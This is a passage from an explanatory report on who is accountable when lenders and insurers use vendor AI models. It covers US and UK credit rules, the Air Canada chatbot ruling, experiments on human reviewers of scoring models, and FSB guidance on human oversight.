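The duty is most specific in US lending. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, normally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to send the adverse action notice. If the lender gives its reasons, they must be specific and must be the principal ones. Regulation B expressly rules out answering that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Telling her only that a vendor's model rejected her amounts to saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

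The official commentary on the regulation is even stricter. The reasons must relate to the factors the lender actually scored, and the lender can't omit a principal factor even if the applicant would find it puzzling. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

The commentary also describes how a lender can choose which reasons to put in the letter. One accepted method compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed. Say the woman asking for $10,000 scores 50 points below that group on recent missed payments, 35 below on card balances, and 5 below on each of two other factors. The letter should name missed payments and card balances. A gradient boosting model doesn't assign fixed points to each factor, so lenders commonly use software that estimates how much each factor moved the score. The commentary accepts other methods if their results are substantially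 similar.

A model change can make these letters wrong without anyone noticing. If the Sunday update gives much more weight to card balances but the lender's letters still use the old calculation, the woman will read that missed payments were the main problem. She might spend six months making every payment on time, leave her card balances where they are, and apply again with no better chance of approval.

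Regulation B excuses an inadvertent error in a notice, which can include a computer malfunction. The lender must show that the error was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably adapted to prevent it. A lender with no procedure for checking its letters after a vendor's update would struggle to use this defence. The defence is the closest US credit law comes to addressing a lender's claim that its vendor was at fault, and it depends on the lender's own precautions.

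If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to tell the applicant in the notice that the credit bureau did not make the decision and can't give the reasons for it. Unlike the CJEU in the SCHUFA case, American law treats the refusal as the lender's decision alone, however closely the lender followed the score.

### What US agencies have withdrawn since 2025

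In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, published a circular on complex algorithms. It concluded that a lender can't defend a missing or vague reason by arguing that it doesn't understand its own model. The bureau can easily withdraw guidance of this kind. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents in one notice, some of them more than a decade old. The withdrawal didn't affect the notice duty, which is in the statute and the regulation, so a lender would have to explain a refusal even without the circular.

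In June 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also withdrew a 2022 proposal that would have set due diligence and monitoring requirements for investment advisers who outsource, and a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software. Neither had taken effect, so advisers' fiduciary duty is unchanged, but they lost a detailed account of what the SEC considered careful outsourcing. Neither agency's withdrawals affected the 2023 third-party guidance, which the banking regulators issued.

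Federal regulators have retreated further on discrimination. A model can have a disparate impact, which means it unintentionally disadvantages a protected group. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and in July the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed amending Regulation B to say that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't support disparate impact claims. The proposal didn't change the rules requiring lenders to give reasons for adverse credit decisions.

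States can still act, as Massachusetts did on 10 July 2025, when its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The attorney general alleged that one of Earnest's underwriting models used the average default rate of the college an applicant had attended. Black and Hispanic students more often attend colleges with high default rates, so the variable counted against them regardless of their own finances. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, had not tested its models for disparate impact, and had sent refused applicants inaccurate reasons. Besides paying, Earnest agreed to set up governance for its models, test them and report to the attorney general.

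Earnest settled, so no court tested these claims, and no vendor's update was involved. The case is useful mainly because much of the attorney general's objection was that Earnest had failed to make certain checks, and a lender could fail to make the same checks on a product it had bought.

### The Consumer Duty and the FCA's October publication

The UK has no list of forbidden reasons. Its broadest protection is the FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. On its page about AI, the FCA says this means products that meet target customers' needs and offer fair value, communication that gives customers the information they need, and proper support. The FCA plans no extra rules for AI. Ben Player, a partner at the law firm TLT, argues in *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026) that the Duty applies to automated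 decisions just as it does to human ones.

The Duty also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, and this requirement bears most directly on model changes. A lender whose contract lets the vendor change the model at will can hardly argue that a bad update was unforeseeable, even if it did not foresee that particular one.

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published an explanation of how it applies these rules to AI, with 20 short case studies. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, firms are responsible for the systems they procure as well as those they develop, including the outputs and outcomes. The publication creates no new requirements, and the FCA intends to update it.

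Several of the failings it describes are about timing. Some firms started using AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. When a risk appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate it or challenge a decision, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability, according to the National Law Review. The Paypers notes that others didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. Such a firm could have excellent approval records for a model it no longer uses.

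In one of the good examples, a firm that used AI to rewrite its complaint replies first tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reads the publication as accepting that firms can't always explain a complex system in technical detail. Customers should still know when a firm is using AI, what part it plays and what they can do if something goes wrong.

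### What "reasonable steps" asks of a named manager

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, firms assign responsibility for each part of the business to named individuals and record what each of them answers for in a Statement of Responsibilities. David Geale, an FCA executive director, told MPs that firms were adopting AI cautiously because "somebody is on the hook" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). When the committee's chair suggested that this meant the chief executive and the chief risk officer, Geale replied that it could also be the head of a business unit.

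According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a regulator can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area, or who broke the conduct rules, which include a duty to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control. The manager isn't automatically liable when the firm breaks a rule, and the regulator has to prove the manager's failure.

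The best illustration so far is an IT failure that didn't involve AI. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new IT platform that a supplier, Sabis, had built and would run. Many customers then couldn't access their accounts. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, fined the bank a total of £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not made sure that the bank kept reassessing the supplier's ability to do the job, or that it had adequate assurance that the supplier was ready.

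AI makes that standard harder to apply because the product keeps changing. When the FCA launched its review of AI in retail finance in January 2026, it asked what reasonable steps mean for a senior manager whose model updates weekly and contains parts the firm doesn't control. TSB had to prepare for one migration date, while a manager with such a model has to prepare for 52 updates a year.

Senior managers don't have to be technical experts, but they must understand enough to oversee and challenge the use of AI, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The head of lending at a bank whose model changes weekly doesn't have to study every set of release notes, but she probably does need to know which decisions depend on the model and arrange for someone competent to be told about each update. She would also want to decide in advance how large a shift in refusals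 should stop the model, and give someone the power to stop it without convening a committee. She needs a record of these arrangements because a regulator may ask about them years later.

That is an inference from general rules. The FCA has not defined which steps are reasonable for AI, and firms have asked it to. Brusnahan reports in *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach* that the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, wanted clearer definitions of both "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight".

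### What the Mills Review found

The FCA's board gave the review to Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the accountability rules are sound but will come under strain. In his view, firms and individuals stay accountable for outcomes even where they do not directly control a model's behaviour or changes to it. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), no respondent asked for a different accountability model. This is not very surprising, since respondents knew the existing rules and nobody had written an alternative.

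Mills sorts uses of AI by what the person does, on a scale from operator to observer. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator works through a task with it. In a consultant arrangement, AI recommends and a person decides. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared, and an observer monitors a system that acts within limits. He finds that the Senior Managers Regime works well for the first three roles. Oversight gets harder with approvers, and with observers, firms will probably struggle to produce evidence of meaningful human control.

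Mills's scale measures how much the person does, not how often the model changes. An underwriter who treats a weekly-updated score as advice belongs in the consultant category, where Mills rates the regime as effective. But the manager responsible for that underwriter still faces the FCA's question about weekly updates. The underwriter may have learned over two years when to distrust the score, and one update can make that experience misleading. Elsewhere, the review warns that approving a model at a single point in time suits these systems badly, and recommends that firms monitor results continuously and that the FCA clarify what reasonable steps involve. According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, how the obligation applies was still an open question after the review.

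### Regulatory, civil and personal accountability

Accountability can mean that a regulator punishes the firm, that a customer claims compensation from it, or that a regulator acts against one of its managers. The same event can lead to all three, and none depends on the others.

| | Who answers | To whom | What can follow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | The firm | A regulator or state attorney general | Fines, orders to change practices, limits on the licence | TSB, £48.65 million |
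| Civil | The firm | The customer, through a court, tribunal or ombudsman | Compensation | Air Canada, C$812 |
| Personal | A named manager | A regulator | A fine or a ban | Carlos Abarca, £81,620 |

Customers' remedies differ by country. A refused US applicant can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. A UK customer can't sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty, but can take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. Fining a manager doesn't directly benefit the customer in either country.

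The Air Canada case comes from outside finance, but it is a clear example of a firm trying to shift civil liability to its software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

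In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt, the customer, had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

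This small claims decision binds no other court, the airline offered little evidence about how the chatbot worked, and the outcome did not depend on a vendor's conduct. But a bank's chatbot that misstated the terms of a loan would raise much the same issue, and the bank would also have to deal with a regulator.

### The argument for the rule

Legal texts tend to state the rule without justifying it. The case for it rests on five facts about the deploying firm, some of which are stronger reasons than others.

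One reason to hold the firm accountable is that it chose the tool and its vendor, decided which customers the model would score, and set the cut-offs. This reason is convincing for a scoring system that a credit committee approved. It is weaker for an AI summary that suddenly appeared in software the firm had used for years, although the firm also makes a choice by leaving the feature on.

The firm also saves money on every loan it approves without an underwriter. If it kept those savings while customers paid for the errors, it would have an incentive to buy the cheapest model and check it as little as possible. The vendor profits too, so this argument supports making the vendor share the cost of errors as much as it supports holding the firm accountable.

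The firm's licence is probably the strongest reason to hold it accountable. A regulator lets a company lend or insure on condition that it runs the business properly, and can withdraw permission if it doesn't. The vendor usually has no such permission to lose. If the contract transferred responsibility to the vendor, a lender could put its legal duties beyond the regulator's reach by buying a model from a software company abroad.

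The firm can stop using the model. A lender that can't prevent an update can still ignore the model's output and send applications to its underwriters, if it has kept enough of them. This is becoming less true as suppliers become harder to replace. In the UK's 2026 survey, the three largest providers of direct access to AI models accounted for 54% of those supplier relationships, according to Lewis Silkin. Firms rated many of their cloud suppliers as both critical and difficult to replace, and only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

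Finally, the customer can reach the firm. A refused loan applicant gets a letter with the lender's name on it, but has no contract with the vendor and may never learn that it exists.

These points justify holding the deploying firm accountable first, but they don't show that it should bear the whole cost in the end. A lender may well have a good claim against its vendor for the Sunday update.

### The objection that the firm can't see or stop the change

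Critics reply that the rule blames firms for what they can neither inspect nor prevent, and there is evidence for that premise. After talking to around 140 firms during 2025, the FCA described judging suppliers' use of AI against a firm's own risk framework as a "challenge", according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* notes that proprietary systems may not be transparent enough for an adviser to demonstrate compliance. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told the Treasury Committee that only 34% of managements felt they fully understood the models they were using.

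According to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), some firms argue that holding senior managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand is unduly burdensome. The FCA responds that it is reasonable to expect senior managers to understand them.

Geale told MPs that he wouldn't expect his supervisors to examine the individual model, which answers much of the objection. Supervisors ask what the firm designed a product to do, what results it produces and what controls surround it. A lender that has never seen the vendor's code can still count the people it refused last week and compare them with those it refused the week before. Before signing, it could also have asked about updates and bought something else if the answers were poor.

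The complaint about fairness to managers is stronger, but the law already accommodates it. A manager who took reasonable steps has a defence even if an update harmed customers. The firm may still owe those customers compensation, because someone has to bear the loss and they had the least say in the matter. The software can't bear it, because AI systems have no legal personality and so nobody can sue or prosecute them, a point for which Mills cites the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales.

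The objection still holds for changes that are too small or too balanced to notice. Suppose the Sunday update leads the lender to refuse forty people it would have approved under the old version, and to approve forty it would have refused. The approval rate doesn't move, so a lending manager who checks it every morning sees nothing wrong. To find the eighty, the lender would have to run the same applications through both versions, and it may no longer have access to the old one. A small credit union with no bargaining power might do everything a sensible regulator could ask and still wrongly refuse forty people, and the rule would still make it answer to them. That is hard on the credit union, but it can at least pursue the vendor under its contract, while the applicants have no contract with the vendor.

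## What experiments and cases show about human reviewers

When a vendor's update leaves the approval rate unchanged, the underwriter who reads individual files may be the only person able to notice that the lender is refusing the wrong people. Researchers have tested whether reviewers notice errors, mostly in lending and mostly with scoring models. The reviewers were often poor at judging when a model was wrong, but in some settings they improved on it, usually because they knew something the model had no data on.

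### Accepting too much, rejecting too much

Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan to a self-employed decorator because his income is irregular, although his bank statements show that he can easily afford it. An underwriter who refuses him without opening the statements shows automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. An underwriter with this aversion might approve a loan that the model had rightly recommended refusing.

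Reviewers can also accept advice selectively, following the model when it agrees with what they already think. An underwriter who distrusts self-employed applicants would accept the model's refusals of them and overrule its approvals. It is hard to tell from the number of overrides (decisions that differ from the AI's recommendation) why reviewers made them. An underwriter who overrides 5% of files might be correcting the model's mistakes or acting on a prejudice.

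*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research on people trusting AI too much or too little. In one experiment, recruiters who trusted a high-performing AI too much did a worse job of screening CVs. Doctors, judges and supply chain workers often discount AI advice that would have helped them. People forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's, and they trust machines less when the task seems subjective or the stakes are high. Experts may also see AI as a threat to their authority.

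### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a model from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant to lend to or hire from each of 12 pairs.

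The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already completed two tasks. In one, which stood in for job performance, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, which stood in for repaying a loan, they received 100 units of experimental money, which tripled to 300, and chose how much to send back. The professionals earned more if the people they picked had added up more sets or returned more money.

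The researchers trained two kinds of model on these results. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. Those with a model saw how it had graded each characteristic. The researchers warned those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

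Professionals who were warned still followed the discriminatory generic model as readily as others followed the fair one. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also made reviewers less likely to choose Italian applicants.

Gaudeul and colleagues nonetheless describe their participants as averse to algorithms, because they followed the advice only loosely. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either model throughout. Advice followed this loosely can still change the overall result. If it changes only a few choices in every hundred, but always in the same direction, it can turn a slight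 preference for women into a slight preference for men.

The experiment was a game with small stakes, and choosing between two strangers isn't the same as deciding whether one borrower can repay. It also had no separate test set for its models, so their reported accuracy, 92% for the generic banking model and 85% for the fair one, may be too high. The result still counts against the common hope that professionals who know a model may be biased will correct for it.

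A refused applicant would find it much harder to prove this kind of influence. The researchers could compare groups of people with and without the AI, but a court would have only one signed file. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is for now the only viable way to prove automation bias. Proof is difficult partly because people may disagree about what the unbiased decision would have been.

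### Judging when the model is wrong

A reviewer who can't tell a good model from a bad one won't notice when an update makes the model worse. Ben Green and Yiling Chen, then both at Harvard, tested this ability in members of the public recruited online for *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). Participants used a risk score to predict either whether a loan applicant would default or whether a defendant released before trial would break the terms of release. The researchers presented the score in several ways.

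Green and Chen set three standards for people using a model's score. They should predict more accurately with the score than without it, they should know how accurate the score and their own predictions are and rely on each accordingly, and they should treat people of different races alike. Almost every way of presenting the score improved accuracy, but none met the other two standards. Participants couldn't judge how well they or the model were doing, and they didn't rely on the model more when it performed better. They also responded to the score differently depending on the race of the person they were assessing. In an earlier experiment on pretrial release, participants were 36.4% more likely to raise their estimate of the risk above the model's when the defendant was Black.

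The participants were laypeople, and experienced underwriters may do better. But underwriters often learn how a loan turned out only months or years later, if at all. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that without feedback on outcomes, they couldn't judge the AI's performance or their own.

A risk score can also change how much weight people give to risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked 2,140 laypeople to make simulated decisions about government loans and pretrial release. Seeing the score made participants in the loan setting more averse to risk, which led them to give out 8.3% less aid. A supervisor might have found each decision reasonable, and the shift was visible only in comparison with people who had not seen the score.

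### Human and automated underwriting of car loans

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) compared 140,000 car loan applications that were randomly assigned to human underwriters or an automated system. The automated loans earned 10.2% more profit per loan and had a 6.8% lower default rate. They also carried higher interest rates, so some of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more.

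In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, human underwriters and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. The humans did worse on riskier and more complicated loans, while the machine's results stayed fairly steady. The gap was also wider where underwriters had more incentive to set the price too low to win the borrower from a rival lender.

The experiment compared people with a machine, and nobody in it supervised the machine's decisions. It still raises doubts about the usual design of a referral band, because lenders tend to automate the easy cases and refer the difficult ones to people, and these underwriters did worst on the difficult ones.

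### Where lenders improve on the model

In *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta found a group of difficult cases that people handled better. The lenders were 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. Each month they received a credit score and a recommended credit limit for every customer from an outside platform, Credit2B. The scores came from a neural network, a type of model that learns patterns from large numbers of past cases. The researchers gave a random half of the companies a slider on the platform to move the recommended limit up or down, and asked them to use it to bring in their expertise and private information.

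The lenders with the slider moved 18% further from the recommendation than the control group did. They shifted credit among their customers, making many small cuts and a few large increases, without lending more overall. Their portfolios then improved in how promptly customers paid and how customers' credit scores changed.

Lenders with the slider had lower credit risk than those without it only when customers were very opaque, meaning private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. Where several lenders were competing for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse risks and won more future orders. That may have been a sensible trade, and a model trained only to predict late payment could not have made it. The study covered only a few months, and trade credit of this kind carries no interest. One of the researchers, Costello, sat on Credit2B's advisory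 board.

A credit application can be difficult because it is complicated or because it is opaque. A complicated file holds a lot of data, such as loans from several lenders, which a model can usually weigh more consistently than a person can. An opaque file holds very little, so a person who telephones the customer can learn something that wasn't in the model's data. Either kind of applicant could get a 7% default score, so a referral band based on the score alone will send both to the underwriter.

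At a lender in China's Zhejiang province, loan officers decided applications from small businesses until 2020, and an AI model then decided them alone until the middle of 2023. The lender brought people back because a regulatory cap of 24% on its interest rates meant it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults, and because competition was pushing it towards less familiar customers. An officer now receives the model's recommendation, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

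Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied the loans that this lender approved in 2024. They estimated what each loan would have earned on the terms the AI recommended and compared that with what it earned on the officer's terms. The officers increased profit on average, but the difference varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent.

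The researchers then looked for what separated good interventions from bad ones. Officers did better when they had used soft information, facts that don't fit easily into a database, such as whether a borrower's family would help or why the business had faced a lawsuit. On a loan of 300,000 yuan, the measures of soft information were each associated with roughly 600 to 1,400 yuan of extra profit. Conflicts of interest, such as sharing a home town with the borrower or trailing colleagues in the number of loans approved, were associated with about 1,700 to 2,900 yuan less profit. The measures of algorithm aversion and fatigue were associated with profit about 700 to 4,300 yuan lower. Fatigue was judged by busy hours and the working days around national holidays.

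These figures depend on estimates of how loans would have performed on terms that nobody offered, and they exclude applicants whom officers refused. The measure of algorithm aversion is also debatable. Chen and colleagues counted officers as averse if they asked a borrower for hard information that the AI had already processed, but a careful officer might do the same to check it.

In July 2024 the lender began judging its officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Conflicts of interest then did less harm and soft information added more value. But aversion to the model and fatigue did more harm, perhaps because officers who feared blame for a default became more reluctant to trust the model.

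### Few overrides, well chosen

The number of overrides matters less than whether they fall on the model's mistakes. Suppose a model decides 900 of 1,000 applications correctly and a reviewer overrides 60 of its decisions. If 40 of those 60 were mistakes, the total of correct decisions rises to 920. If only 20 were, it falls to 880. A reviewer who picked files at random would hit about six mistakes and bring the total down to 852. To break even, half of the overrides have to land on errors, although errors make up only a tenth of the files. (This treats every error as equally costly, while in practice a default usually costs the lender more than a lost customer.)

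*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm. The reviewers had either limited or rich information about the borrower, and did or did not see the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, and the size of the improvement differed across the four arrangements.

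Tian Lu explained the result in an interview in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was already very accurate, and the gain came from a small number of cases in which reviewers spotted its errors. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The useful warning sign was that the factors the algorithm highlighted didn't fit together or didn't fit the case. Reviewers who saw the algorithm's reasons didn't disagree with it much more often, but they were better at choosing when to disagree. The benefit went mainly to good borrowers whom the algorithm would have refused, and risky approvals didn't rise significantly.

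*To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, which describes a microloan experiment that Lu also worked on, supports the same conclusion. When reviewers had both extensive information and the machine's explanations, their decisions led to fewer defaults than the machine's decisions alone and narrowed gaps between men and women.

All the lending experiments described here used scores, grades or yes-or-no recommendations, not summaries written by a language model. They therefore provide limited evidence about the handler who reads a half-page summary of a burst-pipe claim. The reviewers Lu described could see a contradiction between the algorithm's reasons and the case. A language model can write a consistent paragraph that supports a wrong conclusion, so the handler might see no contradiction unless the plumber's invoice is also open.

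### What a banker's involvement does to the client

In financial advice, AI can influence the client as well as the adviser, because the client still has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. Yang and colleagues studied both the advisers' and the clients' decisions at one of Germany's largest savings banks. They trained a model on more than a million past loans from an online lending platform to advise whether a loan was a good investment. It predicted defaults correctly 73% of the time on loans not used in its training.

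Twenty-seven experienced bankers assessed ten loans each, first alone and again after seeing the AI's risk ratings. The bankers had the final say on the advice. Their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases and were on average three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. With only 27 bankers, the study could easily have missed a modest gain or loss.

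In the second stage, 130 customers in the bank's branches decided whether to invest in ten of these loans, first alone and then with advice. The researchers told some customers that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. Customers followed the advice more often when a banker was involved, by 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences in the customers and in the advice. On the four loans where both groups received identical advice, 79% of decisions agreed with it when a banker was involved and 68% when it came from the AI alone.

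Customers probably did not think that the banker had improved the advice. A third group was told that the same advice came from a banker, with no mention of AI, and followed it about as often. A further online experiment suggested that people trusted the human source emotionally but did not conclude that the advice was more accurate.

The extra trust helped customers in this case, because the advice was mostly sound and those who followed it did better. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect works "for better or worse". If a vendor's update made the recommendations worse and the banker kept approving them, the banker's involvement would lead more customers to act on bad advice.

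### Cigna, UnitedHealth and very fast review

Reviewers in the experiments could at least look at each case. Two US health insurance lawsuits concern company staff who, their critics say, lacked the time to do so or the freedom to disagree.

Cigna's PxDx system checks the treatment on a claim against the diagnoses for which the insurer will cover it. When they don't match, a Cigna doctor signs off the denial. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors could sign off 50 denials at a time.

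Cigna disputes that account, saying PxDx is simple sorting technology, not AI, that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment. A reviewer may be able to confirm in a second that two codes don't match, but can't judge in that time whether a particular patient needed the test.

Customers sued in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. The dispute was partly about insurance plans that said a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge found it plausible that PxDx reviews broke that promise. The ruling didn't decide whether the customers' account of the reviews was true.

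UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It came from naviHealth, a company UnitedHealth's group had bought. The families of two patients who had died sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the insurer used the estimate to cut off payment for nursing care over the objections of the patients' own doctors, and that it pressed its employees to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. If that is right, employees were involved in the decisions but had no authority to disagree with the tool. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide to help families and care providers plan, and that its medical directors make coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria.

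The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that more than 90% of the challenged denials were reversed. If those figures are accurate, the right to appeal corrected very few decisions. Out of 10,000 denials, there would be about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. The reversal rate can't be used to estimate that number, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

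In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the judge ruled on whether the claims could proceed, before any trial of the facts.

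In October 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate investigations subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. The rise is consistent with the families' account, but it doesn't establish that nH Predict caused it.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

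Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to supervise the algorithms governments use. The policies are based on the assumption that people can do this, but Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't. People don't reliably spot a model's errors, and their overrides often make decisions worse or less fair. Green also argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm.

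This leads to Green's more serious charge, that an agency can defend a controversial algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. The public may then accept a tool it would otherwise have rejected, even though the tool's flaws remain. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the official, who may have had little chance to prevent it. Green also told the Financial Times in 2025 that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

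He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification.

Green's argument is about governments and needs some adjustment for finance. Private lenders don't put their credit models to a public vote. Financial regulation also keeps banks answerable for their lending decisions, which limits the escape from accountability that Green describes. But the law doesn't prevent false reassurance. The German savings bank experiment measured something close to it, finding that clients were more willing to follow advice once a banker had handled it, even though the banker had not made it more accurate.

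### Replies to Green

Much of Green's evidence comes from experiments in which the person and the model saw the same facts, but loan officers often have information the model lacks. Costello and colleagues found that lenders improved on the model where little public data existed, and the officers in Zhejiang did better when they had learned something from the borrower. Researchers at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin similarly call human judgement indispensable in consumer lending, particularly in ambiguous cases.

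This reply is stronger for some borrowers than for others. An underwriter who reads the same file as the model and never speaks to the applicant has no extra facts to contribute. Officers who do know more than the model may also lose some of that advantage. If their notes about a borrower's family and lawsuits predict repayment, the lender can feed those notes to its next model, and Costello and colleagues already saw signs that models were using information that only loan officers used to have.

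*Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, argues that human oversight serves fairness as accountability and empathy, as well as accuracy. A refused applicant may want to explain that the missed payments date from a stay in hospital, and to hear an answer from someone who can reopen the decision. That is a good reason to provide a reviewer whom customers can reach, but the reviewer may still miss errors in the files of people who never complain. If the allegations against UnitedHealth are accurate, very few people complain.

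Green's critics can also say that he is describing badly designed review. Wang and colleagues found that people made better decisions when they could see the algorithm's reasons, and the Zhejiang lender reduced the cost of conflicts of interest by changing how it judged its staff. The evidence on explanations is mixed, though. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see how the model had graded every characteristic, including gender and nationality, but it still shifted their choices towards men. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which explanations led people to adjust their decisions too far towards the AI's predictions.

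So a firm can't assume that showing reasons will help its own reviewers, who differ in experience, workload and incentives from the people in any of these experiments. Green and his critics disagree less on this point than they seem to, because his proposal would let an institution rely on human reviewers, provided it first had evidence that they catch errors.

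## Setting up human review and testing that it works

A firm can get that evidence only if it plans for it when setting up the review. A lender that never records what its underwriters thought before they saw the score can't work out later whether they added anything. For example, a lender might receive 10,000 loan applications a month and refer the 1,200 that fall between the cut-offs from the earlier loan example, a 6% and a 12% chance of default.

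### Choosing a form of oversight

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has drawn up 12 practices for firms that use AI. Practice 10 deals with human oversight. The June consultation draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), gives six common forms of it. Two are the familiar human-in-the-loop, which the FSB suggests for a health insurance claim because accuracy may matter more than speed, and human-on-the-loop, where a person might step in when the AI's confidence is low. The other four are:

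- AI-in-the-loop: people stay in control, and AI helps them by monitoring performance and sending alerts.
- Human-in-command: people decide how much autonomy a system has and set its limits. The FSB has agents in mind here.
- Kill switch: people can halt the system or restrict what it does.
- Contestability: customers can appeal, for example against a loan refusal that they think is biased.

A firm can add a kill switch and an appeal route to any of the other forms of human supervision, so the main choice is how often a person reviews individual decisions.

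The FSB published the final version of its practices on 15 October. They are voluntary, and smaller firms and lower-risk uses may need less, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the intensity of oversight still depends on how material, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use is. The biggest changes concern agents. The FSB now calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to define clearly when an agent must ask for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

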